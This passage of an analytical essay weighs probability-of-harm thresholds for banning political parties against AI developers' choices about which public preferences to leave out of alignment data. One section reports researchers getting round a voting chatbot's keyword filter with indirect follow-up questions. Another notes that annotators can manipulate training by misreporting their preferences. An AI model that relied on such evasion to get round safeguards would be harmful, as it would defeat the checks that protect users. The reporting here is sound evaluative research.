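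The rule can also account for bans based on violence if the harm counted is the violence itself. Batasuna had no prospect of governing Spain, but the group it supported was already killing and intimidating people. For this harm, p is close to 1 and H is much smaller than for the loss of democracy altogether. If H is 5, q is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the expected benefit of a ban is 2.25, which is still more than a cost of 1. This would explain why the European Court could ignore Batasuna's share of the vote. It also means that a ban needs some prospect of reducing the violence.

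The rule also helps explain why Die Heimat lost its funding after escaping a ban. A more damaging sanction raises p*, so a milder one can be justified against a weaker party. Suppose cutting off funding does 0.05 of damage and reduces the party's chance of success by a tenth. With H at 100 and q at 0.9, the threshold is about 0.6 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for the ban. A party with a 1 per cent chance would then lose its funding but could not be banned.

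This works only if the milder sanction does little harm compared with what it achieves. If cutting the funding removed only a fiftieth of the party's chance, the threshold would be 2.8 per cent, higher than for the ban. The rule also fits German law imperfectly, because the law allows a cut in funding even when the party has no chance at all. The rule would justify that only if the cut did no harm. In the case of Die Heimat, it did almost none, and DW called the case partly symbolic. The better defence of the German provision is that a state need not pay for attacks on its own constitution, whatever the party's chance of success.

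When a milder sanction exists, a ban should be compared with it rather than with doing nothing. The European Court made a similar point in the Democratic Society Party case, noting that Turkish law would have allowed cutting the party's state funding instead of dissolving it. The German judges replied in 2017 that each country may decide whether to have graduated sanctions. Even so, a ban is harder to justify when a milder measure would remove most of the danger.

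### When to act

The rule does not account for how soon a harm would occur. A harm in ten years is about as bad as the same harm next month, so the best reason to consider timing is that a distant danger leaves time to learn more and to try something else. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1927 that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence", a passage Douglas quoted in his Dennis dissent.

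The simple rule leaves this out because it compares excluding a party now with never excluding it, when a government can also wait to see whether the party grows. For example, a small party might have a 10 per cent chance of becoming large. If it grows, it will have a 20 per cent chance of abolishing democracy, and if it stays small it will have none, so its overall chance today is 2 per cent. In this example, q is 0.9, r is 0.8, H is 100 and C is 1.

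Banning the party today prevents an expected harm of 1.44 and causes a harm of 1, for a net benefit of 0.44, so the rule favours a ban. Suppose instead that the government waits and bans the party only if it grows. If the later ban would work equally well and still cause a harm of 1, its net benefit would be 13.4. The party grows only one time in ten, so waiting is worth 1.34, about three times as much as acting now. The gain comes from avoiding a needless ban in the other nine cases.

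Waiting can also make a ban more damaging and less effective, since it then affects more voters and may meet more resistance. Molier and Rijpkema cite two further problems with a late ban. Eva Brems warns of public outrage, and Jörn Ipsen expects people to say that the other parties are getting rid of a competitor. Suppose that by the time of a later ban, C has risen to 5 and r has fallen to 0.4. The net benefit of that ban is only 2.2, and the value of waiting falls to 0.22, half the value of an immediate ban.

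Whether waiting is wise therefore depends on how quickly a ban becomes less effective and more damaging. Waiting carried little risk in the Brandenburg case because the police could still arrest a speaker who began to incite a crowd to immediate violence, whereas a party that wins an election may control the police. Justice Robert Jackson, who voted to uphold the Dennis convictions, drew a similar distinction. He wanted to keep the "clear and present danger" test for a hot-headed speech on a street corner, but not for an organised conspiracy, because he thought the test would protect the conspirators until it was too late to act.

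His distinction is a good reason not to apply the Brandenburg test to party bans. It is a weaker reason to ban parties with no prospects, since a government that accounts for how slow proceedings are can usually see a party growing and apply for a ban in time.

### Mistakes about a party's aims

The simple rule also assumes that a ban costs the same whether or not the judges are right about the party. But wrongly banning a democratic party is worse than banning a party that really wants to end democracy. Let C stand for the cost of a justified ban and M for the cost of a mistaken one. The threshold then becomes

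p* = (C + M × (1 − q)/q) / (r × H)

If M equals C, this is the same as the simple rule. Suppose instead that a mistaken ban does ten times as much damage as a justified one. With C at 1, H at 100 and r at 0.5, the threshold is 22 per cent if q is 0.5, and 4.2 per cent if q is 0.9. Better evidence about a party's aims therefore lowers the threshold much more than under the simple rule, where the same change in q lowered it only from 4 to 2.2 per cent.

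Under either version of the rule, a party's strength can compensate for some doubt about its aims, and for almost any doubt if H is large enough. This matters for the AfD, whose chance of power is much easier to establish than its aims.

For example, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a party wants to abolish democracy, but a 90 per cent chance that it would succeed if it did. With H at 1,000 and r at 0.5, the expected benefit of a ban is 4.5. If a ban has a cost of 1, the simple rule would ban the party even though it is almost certainly innocent. Setting the cost of a mistaken ban at 10 raises the expected cost to 9.91, so the party is not banned. But if H is 10,000, the expected benefit is 45 and the party is banned.

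Courts avoid this result by requiring proof of the party's aims first, as a separate condition. A high chance of success cannot make up for missing proof. This protects an innocent party better than any choice of numbers, and it is a serious reason not to let a single product decide the whole case.

### Where the rule breaks down

There is no agreed scale for H. Losing democracy could mean a few years of rigged elections or a dictatorship that murders millions. People who agree on every fact about a party may still differ tenfold on how bad its success would be, and their thresholds will then differ tenfold too. C is not much easier to measure, because it includes the loss to voters, the precedent for later governments and the risk that some supporters turn to violence.

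The forecasts are no better. If a judge puts a party's chance at 2 per cent but could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 per cent, and a threshold of 2.2 per cent is of little use. Jackson thought that deciding whether the communists posed a clear and present danger would require judges to "make a prophecy", and that their answers would reflect their own political preferences. Vinson himself conceded that the standard was "not a neat, mathematical formulary".

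The rulings deal with unreliable forecasts in different ways. Jackson and the KPD judges required no forecast of success, which allows the state to punish or ban people who could never have done much harm. The Brandenburg judges allowed punishment only when the danger was so near that little forecasting was needed. In 2017 the German judges required a forecast only of whether success was possible, which is easier to decide than whether its probability is 2 or 4 per cent. That test is probably precise enough for a party as weak as the NPD or as strong as the AfD.

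The effect of a ban is at least as hard to predict as the party's success. Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but had little faith that they would stop the movement, writing that "Communism will not go to jail with these Communists." The SRP did not regroup after its ban, which suggests a fairly high r. The Welfare Party's politicians soon returned to power, though with a different programme. If a ban makes a movement stronger, r is negative and the rule never supports exclusion, however dangerous the party is.

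A deeper objection is that political rights should not depend on this kind of calculation. In 1951 Douglas still accepted that speech could lose its protection in an extreme emergency. By 1969 he and Justice Hugo Black wanted to abandon the "clear and present danger" test. Douglas had reread the old cases and concluded that the threats were "often loud but always puny", and that judges attached to the existing order had made them look serious. On this view, the state should punish only deeds, not beliefs or advocacy.

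The objection is a serious one because the rule does not take a party's conduct into account. A party that merely hopes for a dictatorship could have a high p because other people are working towards one, and under the rule it might then be banned for their actions. German law prevents this by requiring that the party itself work systematically towards its aims. But a state that responds only to deeds may act too late, since a party could campaign peacefully, win an election and only then abolish elections.

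It therefore seems best to decide first, on the basis of rights, whether a party may be excluded at all, and only then to weigh harms and probabilities. German law already works roughly this way, since judges must apply fixed conditions while applicants have political discretion over whether to seek a ban. The rule is more useful to applicants than to judges, provided that applicants treat its result as one argument among several.

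## How AI projects decide which preferences to leave out

Courts that ban a party publish their reasons, so anyone can check how much danger they required before banning it. AI developers who collect people's preferences also exclude some preferences, but they usually treat this as part of cleaning the data. In the projects that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, nobody set a minimum probability of harm for excluding a preference. Only OpenAI's internal reviewers, in 2025, appear to have considered the risk of harm.

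### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The rules would form a constitution, a list of written principles to guide a model's training. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues believe the project produced the first language model to learn from principles the public supplied (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

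The 1,002 participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers first screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because trial runs without this filter had produced poor data. They thought this would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by then. But the other 42 per cent are a large group to risk leaving out of a public consultation.

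The researchers then moderated the statements, using criteria they had set beforehand. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and statements that were irrelevant, too badly phrased to understand, or in their view hateful or offensive. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of those submitted.

"Hateful or offensive" is the criterion closest to a party ban, and it does not depend on how many people agree. The moderators would presumably have removed a proposal to take the vote away from a religious minority even if only one participant wanted it. But they might have kept a politely worded proposal for a one-party state, because they were looking for hostility, which often but not always accompanies anti-democratic aims.

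They did consider whether a statement could have any effect. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution would not give the model any means of reporting crimes. Under the German court's potentiality test, by contrast, a party with no chance of success may stay. Both rules make sense, because dissolving even a harmless party does serious damage, while deleting a useless training instruction does almost none.

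### The consensus rule

Huang and colleagues chose among the remaining statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

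If 95 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B agree with a statement, its score is 0.76. If support in group B falls to 70 per cent, the score is about 0.67. The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement would enter the constitution in the first case but not the second. Group size does not affect the score, so a small group can block a statement that nearly everyone else supports.

This rule protects minorities against an anti-democratic majority. If 95 per cent of a large group wanted the model to favour one religion in politics, and only 30 per cent of a small group agreed, the score would be 0.285 and the statement would fail. But the rule ignores content. A statement that the model should defend minority voting rights would also fail, with a score of 0.57, if 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other supported it. The constitution would then contain nothing on the subject,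 and the model's behaviour would depend on its other principles and training.

The researchers based the cut-off on length, not on how dangerous a statement was. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas too. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length so that training would work and they could compare the resulting models. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the public's would have included more contested statements.

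### OpenAI's review of public proposals

OpenAI ran an exercise of about the same size two years later. Its Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave, and *Collective alignment* (2025) compares that document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, without having read the Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time on average. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

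Some preferences were left out before participants ranked anything, because OpenAI chose the prompts and used models to write the answers. The answers were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions, but participants could rank only the answers the models had written. They could still describe what they wanted in their own words.

Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and the risk of harm did matter in the internal review that followed. OpenAI says the reviewers weighed the public's preferences against its safety policy, practical constraints and risks that the survey could not show, such as mass manipulation.

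According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), participants wanted the models to produce tailored political content and write erotica for adults, but OpenAI adopted neither change. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) cites the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals as a reason for rejecting tailored political content. OpenAI points out that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model.

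The argument about political content is a good one. A person who ranks a single tailored message is judging only that message, which may be harmless, while the danger comes from millions of them. Adding up these judgments cannot reveal a harm that nobody was asked to consider. But OpenAI gave no estimate of how likely mass manipulation was, or of how low the risk would have to be for it to accept the proposal, so an outsider cannot tell how high a threshold the reviewers applied.

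German law separates the bodies that apply for a ban from the court that decides. In this exercise, a single company chose the questions, drafted the changes and decided whether to adopt them. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Refusing a proposal takes away nobody's vote, so the procedure does not need to be as strict as a court's. Still, a company that declines a popular proposal could reasonably say what evidence would change its mind.

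### A follow-up that kept the conflicts

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used material from the same study to find out why people preferred one answer to another. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. Language models helped remove criteria that were unclear, contradictory, irrelevant or not really criteria, such as "I like this". The published list of reasons for removal does not include hateful or anti-democratic content.

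The full dataset keeps some illiberal options and records how participants rated them. In one prompt, a fictional manager considered women too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. One criterion for the response was that the model should comply as long as its advice stayed within the law. Participants gave this criterion a negative average rating, so no moderator had to delete it. This works only as long as most participants reject such options.

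A small number of people can also have a large influence on the scores. When Hitzig and colleagues use the full dataset to score a model's answer, they weight each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. If they gave it 10, its weight is 10 × 1 = 10, the same as for a criterion that sixteen people rated at 5 on average (5 × 2 = 10). This potential influence is a reason to check the content of added criteria before training a model on them.

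The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated criteria for each prompt, this time leaving out any that conflicted with the others selected. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the group's dominant views. They recommend both versions mainly for research and for diagnosing model behavior, and warn that using the scores as a training target without safeguards could amplify harmful criteria.

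### A voting tool that blocked questions

*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) tested two AI chatbots that voters could ask about the parties' positions before Germany's federal election in February 2025. One of them, WAHLWEISE, blocked questions containing certain words. When the researchers asked it for each party's position on 54 terms from the domestic intelligence agency's website, it blocked 43 of the terms, replied that it lacked context for nine and answered two.

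The test of WAHLWEISE shows what happens when developers exclude political content by keyword, but the filter applied only to questions. WAHLWEISE did not combine users' preferences into a rule, and blocking a question did not remove any party from the ballot.

The tool blocked "NPD" but not "Die Heimat", the party's new name, for which it only reported a lack of context. It blocked the KPD, which the Federal Constitutional Court had banned, and the DKP, which is legal. It also blocked "racism" and "socialism". Because a list of words cannot distinguish between supporting an idea, opposing it and asking about it, a voter who wanted to know which parties had plans against racism got no answer.

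The filter was also easy to evade. Dormuth and colleagues first asked about education and digital policy, and then asked which party was closest to the values associated with a blocked term. This got around the filter for every blocked term, and the answers were sometimes nonsensical and dangerous. WAHLWEISE linked the liberal Free Democrats with a banned far-right group, saying both had a "liberal and cosmopolitan attitude". The second chatbot, Wahl.Chat, appeared to block terms in its answers instead, which made it difficult to test in the same systematic way.

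### Limits on what a model may do

Developers also restrict a model's outputs, whatever preferences went into its training. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec put platform rules, which OpenAI sets, above instructions from the businesses and individuals who use its models. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, records that one of these rules barred the model from facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". OpenAI said later that year that public proposals were less likely to change rules at this level. Users cannot change these rules, but OpenAI can, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts.

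The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. These apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing the forbidden thing. In less obvious cases, Claude is supposed to judge how legitimate the attempt is, using criteria such as whether those gaining power would remain accountable.

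A model deciding whether to refuse a request should take into account how likely the request is to be part of an illegitimate seizure of power, but not how likely the seizure is to succeed. It should refuse to help three people plan a hopeless coup just as it should refuse a general with an army. This resembles the German rule on party funding, which applies however weak the party is. Refusing to help is a much milder measure than preventing someone from taking part in politics, so it needs less justification. If such limits work, they might even make it unnecessary to filter people's preferences beforehand.

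### Responding to everyone's values

People who want AI systems to reflect many different values disagree about which, if any, to leave out. Some want a system to respond to every person's values, an approach called "deep democracy". People with an unusual concern that matters enormously to them may get nothing from a majority vote, but a system that looked for compromises could often give them much of what they want while others gave up little.

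It is hard to say what procedure AI projects should use to decide which preferences to leave out. Every way of combining preferences involves tradeoffs, and someone still has to decide who takes part. A single AI system that governed everyone could be illegitimate even if it took everyone's values into account. It is also unclear how much an AI company can do about this, because its models are mostly used for individual users' tasks, not to carry out one shared plan for society.

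Counting strong feelings more heavily can also help the opponents of democracy. Under quadratic voting, for example, casting *n* votes on an issue takes *n*² credits. Suppose each of 100 people has 100 credits. Eight of them spend all their credits on a proposal to end elections and cast 10 votes each, or 80 in total. If 60 others spend one credit each against it, the proposal wins by 80 votes to 60. Those 60 would have to notice the danger first, but they could then defeat the proposal by spending four credits each, which would give them 120 votes.

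Deep democracy therefore needs a limit too. If someone wants to disenfranchise a minority, a system can address whatever fear lies behind the wish, but it cannot grant the wish, because the minority's values would then no longer count. This is a reason to exclude that outcome while still counting everything else the person wants.

### A floor below which pluralism stops

In *Position*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject aggregated preferences as the main goal of alignment. They want developers to make models competent, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Under their proposal, public support cannot override these requirements, but a model should otherwise adapt to local language and customs, and to real disagreements about values, such as growth versus conservation.

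Kazeev and Phan support this with surveys showing how many people hold views that AI companies publicly reject. About 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents say that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan accept that bribery can be a rational response to corrupt institutions and do not blame these attitudes on bad character, but they argue that a model which helps people adapt to corruption also helps preserve it.

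Critics can object that such a floor is just a set of Western values. Kazeev and Phan answer that each part of it can be judged by a standard other than public opinion. A claim is accurate if it matches reality, and the outcomes of advice show whether it was competent. A model is honest if it says what it internally represents as true, and it respects the rule of law if it supports predictable rules that bind everyone, including the state.

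This is a reasonable defence of accuracy, but it reveals a gap on democracy. Suppose a parliament lawfully abolishes women's right to vote, announces the change honestly and applies it predictably. It is not obvious which part of the floor this violates. Kazeev and Phan oppose such discrimination and do not think every statute is just, but their floor includes neither equality nor democracy. The German constitutional core includes human dignity and democracy as well as the rule of law, so it would clearly exclude this policy. A floor meant to keep out anti-democratic options has to mention political equality, even though no external measurement can prove that people ought to have it.

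### Only reasonable views

Many supporters of pluralism already accept some limits. Kazeev and Phan cite work by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues on "Overton pluralism", in which a model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question. Its supporters allow developers to exclude unreasonable or hateful answers. Kazeev and Phan also cite Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who look to human rights or principles of fair deliberation for these limits.

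A filter based on the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society currently treats as acceptable, moves with public opinion. If support for a one-party state grew from 1 to 40 per cent, many people would start to treat it as a normal position. A model that followed the window would then begin to present it as a reasonable answer, so the filter would stop excluding the option just as it became a serious danger. A limit based on human rights would not move, but developers would have to defend it against a large part of the public.

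Calling a view unreasonable also doesn't settle what to do about it. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the idea of reasonable pluralism famous, thought a free society should restrict an intolerant group only when it has good reason to fear for its own security or for free institutions. On his account, a view can be unreasonable because of its content, but it must also be dangerous to justify restricting the people who hold it. A developer who deletes every unreasonable preference at the start never considers whether those preferences pose a danger.

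## Applying a probability threshold to an AI aggregate

A developer who wants to exclude only dangerous preferences has to judge how dangerous each preference is. The German test for a political party is whether its success is at least possible. The closest equivalent in an AI system is the chance that an anti-democratic option gets into the aggregate or changes what else is in it. This chance depends on how many people want the option and on the aggregation rule, which the developer chooses.

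### Three people in a hundred

Suppose three of 100 people want X, a policy that would take the vote away from a religious minority, and the other 97 want to keep the current law. X's chance of being chosen depends heavily on the rule used to aggregate their preferences.

| Rule | What happens to X |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | X fails by 97 to 3 |
| A randomly drawn person settles each decision | 3% chance each time, 78% chance of at least one win in 50 decisions |
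| Sum of reported gains and losses, without limits | if the 97 each report a loss of 1, X wins once each supporter reports a gain above 32.3 |
| Everyone has a veto | X fails, but its supporters can block everything else until they get concessions |

Under the random rule, the chance that none of 50 separate draws picks one of the three supporters is 0.97^50, or 22 per cent. After 23 draws, X is more likely than not to have won at least once.

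The developer could instead draw one person and follow that person in all 50 decisions. X would have a 3 per cent chance of winning anything, but if it won, it would win all 50 times. The expected number of wins is 1.5 either way. If every win does the same amount of harm, the two methods are equally bad. If a single win is enough to disenfranchise the minority for good, separate draws are 26 times as likely to cause that. A threshold such as 5 per cent therefore means little until the developer says whether it applies to one decision or to the system's whole lifetime.

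Standard AI training resembles a random rule. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that training on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on each person's welfare as drawing an annotator at random for every question and copying that annotator's choice. The proof assumes that people's preferences are linear in a fixed list of features, and that questions occur in the same proportions in training and in use. The equivalence is between averages over all questions, so a trained model would not necessarily choose X exactly 3 per cent of the time.

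The strength of the training matters too. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(β × score)

where β sets how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. Suppose the original model is equally likely to support or reject X, and the scores correctly reflect that 3 per cent of people prefer it. If β is 1, the trained model supports X 3 per cent of the time. If β is 2, it does so about 0.1 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one win in 50 decisions falls from 78 to about 5 per cent. If β is 0.5, it supports X 15 per cent of the time. Strong training thus suppresses a small anti-democratic minority, but it would amplify an anti-democratic majority. If 60 per cent of people preferred X, a model with β at 2 would support it 69 per cent of the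 time.

When the developer adds up reported gains, X's supporters can win by reporting a large enough number. A cap on reports would prevent this. With a cap of 10, the three supporters could report at most 30 points against 97, and X would need ten supporters to win.

But a cap also limits people who have a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Standard training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, although the information would help poorer students far more than it would bother the others. A religious minority about to lose the vote is in the same position as those students. A cap low enough to restrain three fanatics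 who want to disenfranchise that minority may also limit how much the minority's own objections count.

It is also hard to design a method that gives people no reason to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that annotators can manipulate existing training methods by misreporting their preferences. According to the paper, any method that removes the incentive to misreport falls short of the best achievable welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

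Miller (2025), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, studies cases in which each person states a range of acceptable positions, such as how far left or right a model's answer may lean. His rules set common limits by discarding a fixed number of the most extreme endpoints on each side. If a rule discards three, it takes at least four extremists to move the limit. The rule doesn't depend on the content of the views, so nobody can accuse the developer of censoring a particular opinion. For the same reason, it cannot exclude a one-party state if enough people accept one.

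### From the aggregate to the world

Even if X wins and a chatbot recommends disenfranchisement, nobody has yet lost the right to vote. The chance of real success is the chance that X enters the aggregate multiplied by the chance that the system, or someone following its advice, then brings X about. That second chance may be one in a million for a chatbot, but it could be close to one for a system that manages an electoral register.

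The European Court did not estimate the equivalent second step in the Welfare Party case. A developer can make the same mistake by treating a win in a preference survey as a change in the law.

The first step is easier to measure for an AI system than for a party, because the developer has the data and can recount it, while a court cannot rerun an election without the party. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, did a similar recount with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. They estimated how much each vote influenced the ranking, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, a leading model had lost to one ranked far below it.

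Another benchmark, MT-bench, used expert annotators and carefully written questions, and was much more stable. The researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human judgments to change the leader. The test takes less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes, but it can miss some fragile results. Because it looks for the most damaging votes to remove, it shows how close a result is, not how likely anyone is to overturn it. A developer could use the test to check whether a handful of people who favour X have changed an outcome, including one unrelated to X.

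### A hopeless option can decide the result

Suppose 100 people rank two ordinary policies (L and M) and one anti-democratic policy (X). Each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last.

| Group | Ranking | L | M | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 people | L, M, X | 102 | 51 | 0 |
| 49 people | M, X, L | 0 | 98 | 49 |
| Total | | 102 | 149 | 49 |

M wins by 149 points to 102. X is nobody's first choice and finishes far behind, so a developer who looks only at its chance of winning would leave it in. But if the developer removes X, L beats M by 51 to 49, so the decision about X determines which of two legitimate policies wins.

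M's victory may be fair. Nobody ranks M last, while 49 people rank L last, so M is arguably the better compromise. Including X helps to show this, because someone who prefers even X to L probably dislikes L strongly.

However, people can misreport their preferences. Suppose all 49 supporters of M consider X the worst option and rank M, L, X. L then wins by 151 points to 149. If three of them falsely rank X above L, M wins by 149 to 148. X changes the result even though it has only 3 of the 300 points and no sincere supporters.

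Paraphrases make the rule even more sensitive. Suppose only one of the 49 ranks X above L. Each option gets a point whenever a person prefers it to another option, so L wins by 150 to 149. If the developer instead includes three differently worded versions of X, L gets 51 points against M and 99 against each version of X, or 348 in total. M gets 49 against L and 100 against each version of X, or 349. M now wins because X appears three times and one person ranks it above L, even though X itself cannot win.

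Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily produce such near-copies, and they describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The correction works only as well as the developer's measure of similarity, and two sentences can look alike even when one protects the right to vote and the other abolishes it.

### When training follows the points rule

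This points rule is the Borda count, and standard reward-model training ranks answers in the same order under certain conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which annotators compare randomly chosen pairs of answers. Halpern and colleagues' survey has a version that covers one prompt at a time and assumes that the developer knows, for each pair of answers, what share of the population prefers one to the other, and that the reward model can give every answer its own score.

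When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, the average win rate it predicts for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their actual average win rates, which is the Borda order.

In the first example, 49 per cent of people prefer M to L and everyone prefers M to X, so M's average win rate is 74.5 per cent. L's is 51 per cent and X's is 24.5 per cent. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores imply that about 67 per cent of people prefer M to L, although only 49 per cent do. This error occurs because the reward model has to fit all three comparisons with one score per answer. Without X, it would correctly predict that 51 per cent prefer L to M.

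Real training rarely meets these conditions. Annotators see few of the possible pairs, and one network scores every answer, so improving one score also shifts others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank an answer below one that every annotator considers worse. The proof does not show how often this happens. In the overview of *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) say only that combining comparisons in this way "resembles" rules such as the Borda count.

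Some developers also replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Under the same ideal conditions, the reward model ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, a method called the Copeland rule. In the first example, L beats both M and X by 51 to 49, so it wins with or without X. Removing an option can still change the winner when majorities form a cycle, with L beating M, M beating X and X beating L.

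A developer therefore cannot assume that training follows the Borda count exactly or that losing options are harmless. In practice, the developer can train or count with and without X and compare the results. If they differ, the developer can ask people directly whether they prefer L or M.

### Where the legal analogy fails

The comparison with party-ban law fails in several ways. Most basically, courts act against organised conduct, not opinions. An annotator who prefers a bad answer has only given an opinion, usually because the developer asked for it. There is no statement from a party leader and no organisation whose purposes a judge could examine.

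Almost no individual preference would meet the legal conditions if they applied directly. But removing one option from a survey is a much milder measure than banning a party, so a developer can reasonably act on less evidence than a court would need. Coordinated fake votes are closer to conduct than individual preferences are, and a developer can exclude them because they are fake, whatever they support.

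A more serious difference is that the developer acts as both applicant and judge. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, explains why this is hard to avoid. Someone has to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them before there can be an aggregate, so these decisions cannot be based on the aggregate itself. Designers can abuse this power by counting only their allies or by asking loaded questions. A filter against anti-democratic options gives them another way to abuse it, because they can label opinions anti-democratic when they are merely inconvenient.

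Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard for judging which ways of influencing the aggregate are acceptable. The constitutional core in German law could supply part of that standard, but it would not settle who applies it. A company could imitate the German separation of applicants and judges by letting one group propose exclusions and an independent panel approve them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers whether the values built into an AI system can coerce people and so require a democratic justification. At least for some uses, it favours combining expert judgment with public input, along with safeguards against AI monopolies and overly uniform systems. These safeguards matter here because a person who objects to one company's filter can switch to another company's model only if one exists with a different filter.

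Courts and developers also differ in how easily their mistakes can be corrected. Voters can usually remove a government at the next election, unless it has abolished elections. A developer can retrain a model, sometimes within weeks, but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. A developer who can easily revise the model can wait to see whether X gains influence, but one who cannot revise it has to decide before release, on whatever evidence there is.

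Finally, a national court judges a party in one country, but a single model may serve users in many. Suppose 3 million of a model's 100 million users want X, and all of them live in a country where the model has 5 million users. X has 3 per cent support overall but 60 per cent in that country. A majority vote of all users would reject X, but a version of the model tuned to that country's preferences would adopt it. Local tuning can therefore make X more likely to be adopted where it is most dangerous.

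Courts can also rely on a country's history, as the German judges did with Weimar and the Strasbourg judges with Turkish secularism. A global developer has no single history to use, and may face governments that want the opposite of what a democratic filter would do. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require a model to stay silent from laws that require it to endorse a claim. A model can obey a demand for silence and, where the law allows, tell the user about it. If a government demands that the model affirm something false, they think the developer has to obey or leave the market.

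### Excluding on content alone

Under this policy, the developer removes X because of its content, however few people want it. The case for the policy is strong because excluding an option does so little harm. In the illustrative rule used earlier to compare legal thresholds, a ban with a harm of 1 required a 2.2 per cent chance of success. If removing an option from a list does a thousandth as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.0022 per cent, and estimating the chance is hardly worth the effort. Removing X before the count also prevents its presence from affecting whether L or M wins, as long as the filter catches every paraphrase.

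The main objection is that someone has to define "anti-democratic", and the definition can expand. Taking the vote away from a religious minority is clearly anti-democratic, but democracies disagree about whether prisoners and sixteen-year-olds should vote, and whether foreign residents should vote in local elections. A developer who treats every restriction of the vote as anti-democratic would settle these disputes by excluding one side's position from the aggregate. A narrow definition, like the German constitutional core, limits this danger.

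The policy is defensible if the developer excludes only options that would clearly end equal participation or the basic rights it depends on, removes the option but not the person who chose it, and publishes the list so that others can challenge it. The case for exclusion is strongest when the aggregate will bind people who did not take part. It is weak in research on what the public thinks, because deleting unpleasant answers would make the findings false.

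### Excluding on possible success

A developer who follows the NPD judgment would leave X in unless there were solid evidence that it could affect the aggregate. This shows participants more respect than filtering by content would, which matters when deletion does harm. In a public consultation, for example, people may stop trusting the organisers if their proposals are deleted, even if the proposals had no chance of affecting the result.

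But "possible" means something different for a system that makes millions of decisions. If each decision followed the preference of one person drawn at random, and only one person in a million wanted X, X would still have a 63 per cent chance of winning at least once in a million separate draws. Under such a rule, the policy excludes almost everything that a ban based on content alone would exclude. Under majority rule, it lets X stay until its support approaches half. The developer then has to overrule nearly half the participants, who will reasonably ask why nobody objected earlier.

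Applying a probability threshold makes most sense when a rule without randomness makes a small number of decisions and the developer can recount whenever the data or the options change. In each recount, the developer has to test whether X changes the result as well as whether it wins. Otherwise the developer would miss cases where X's supporters use a veto to extract concessions without winning, and cases where X affects the contest between L and M.

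### Excluding on imminent success

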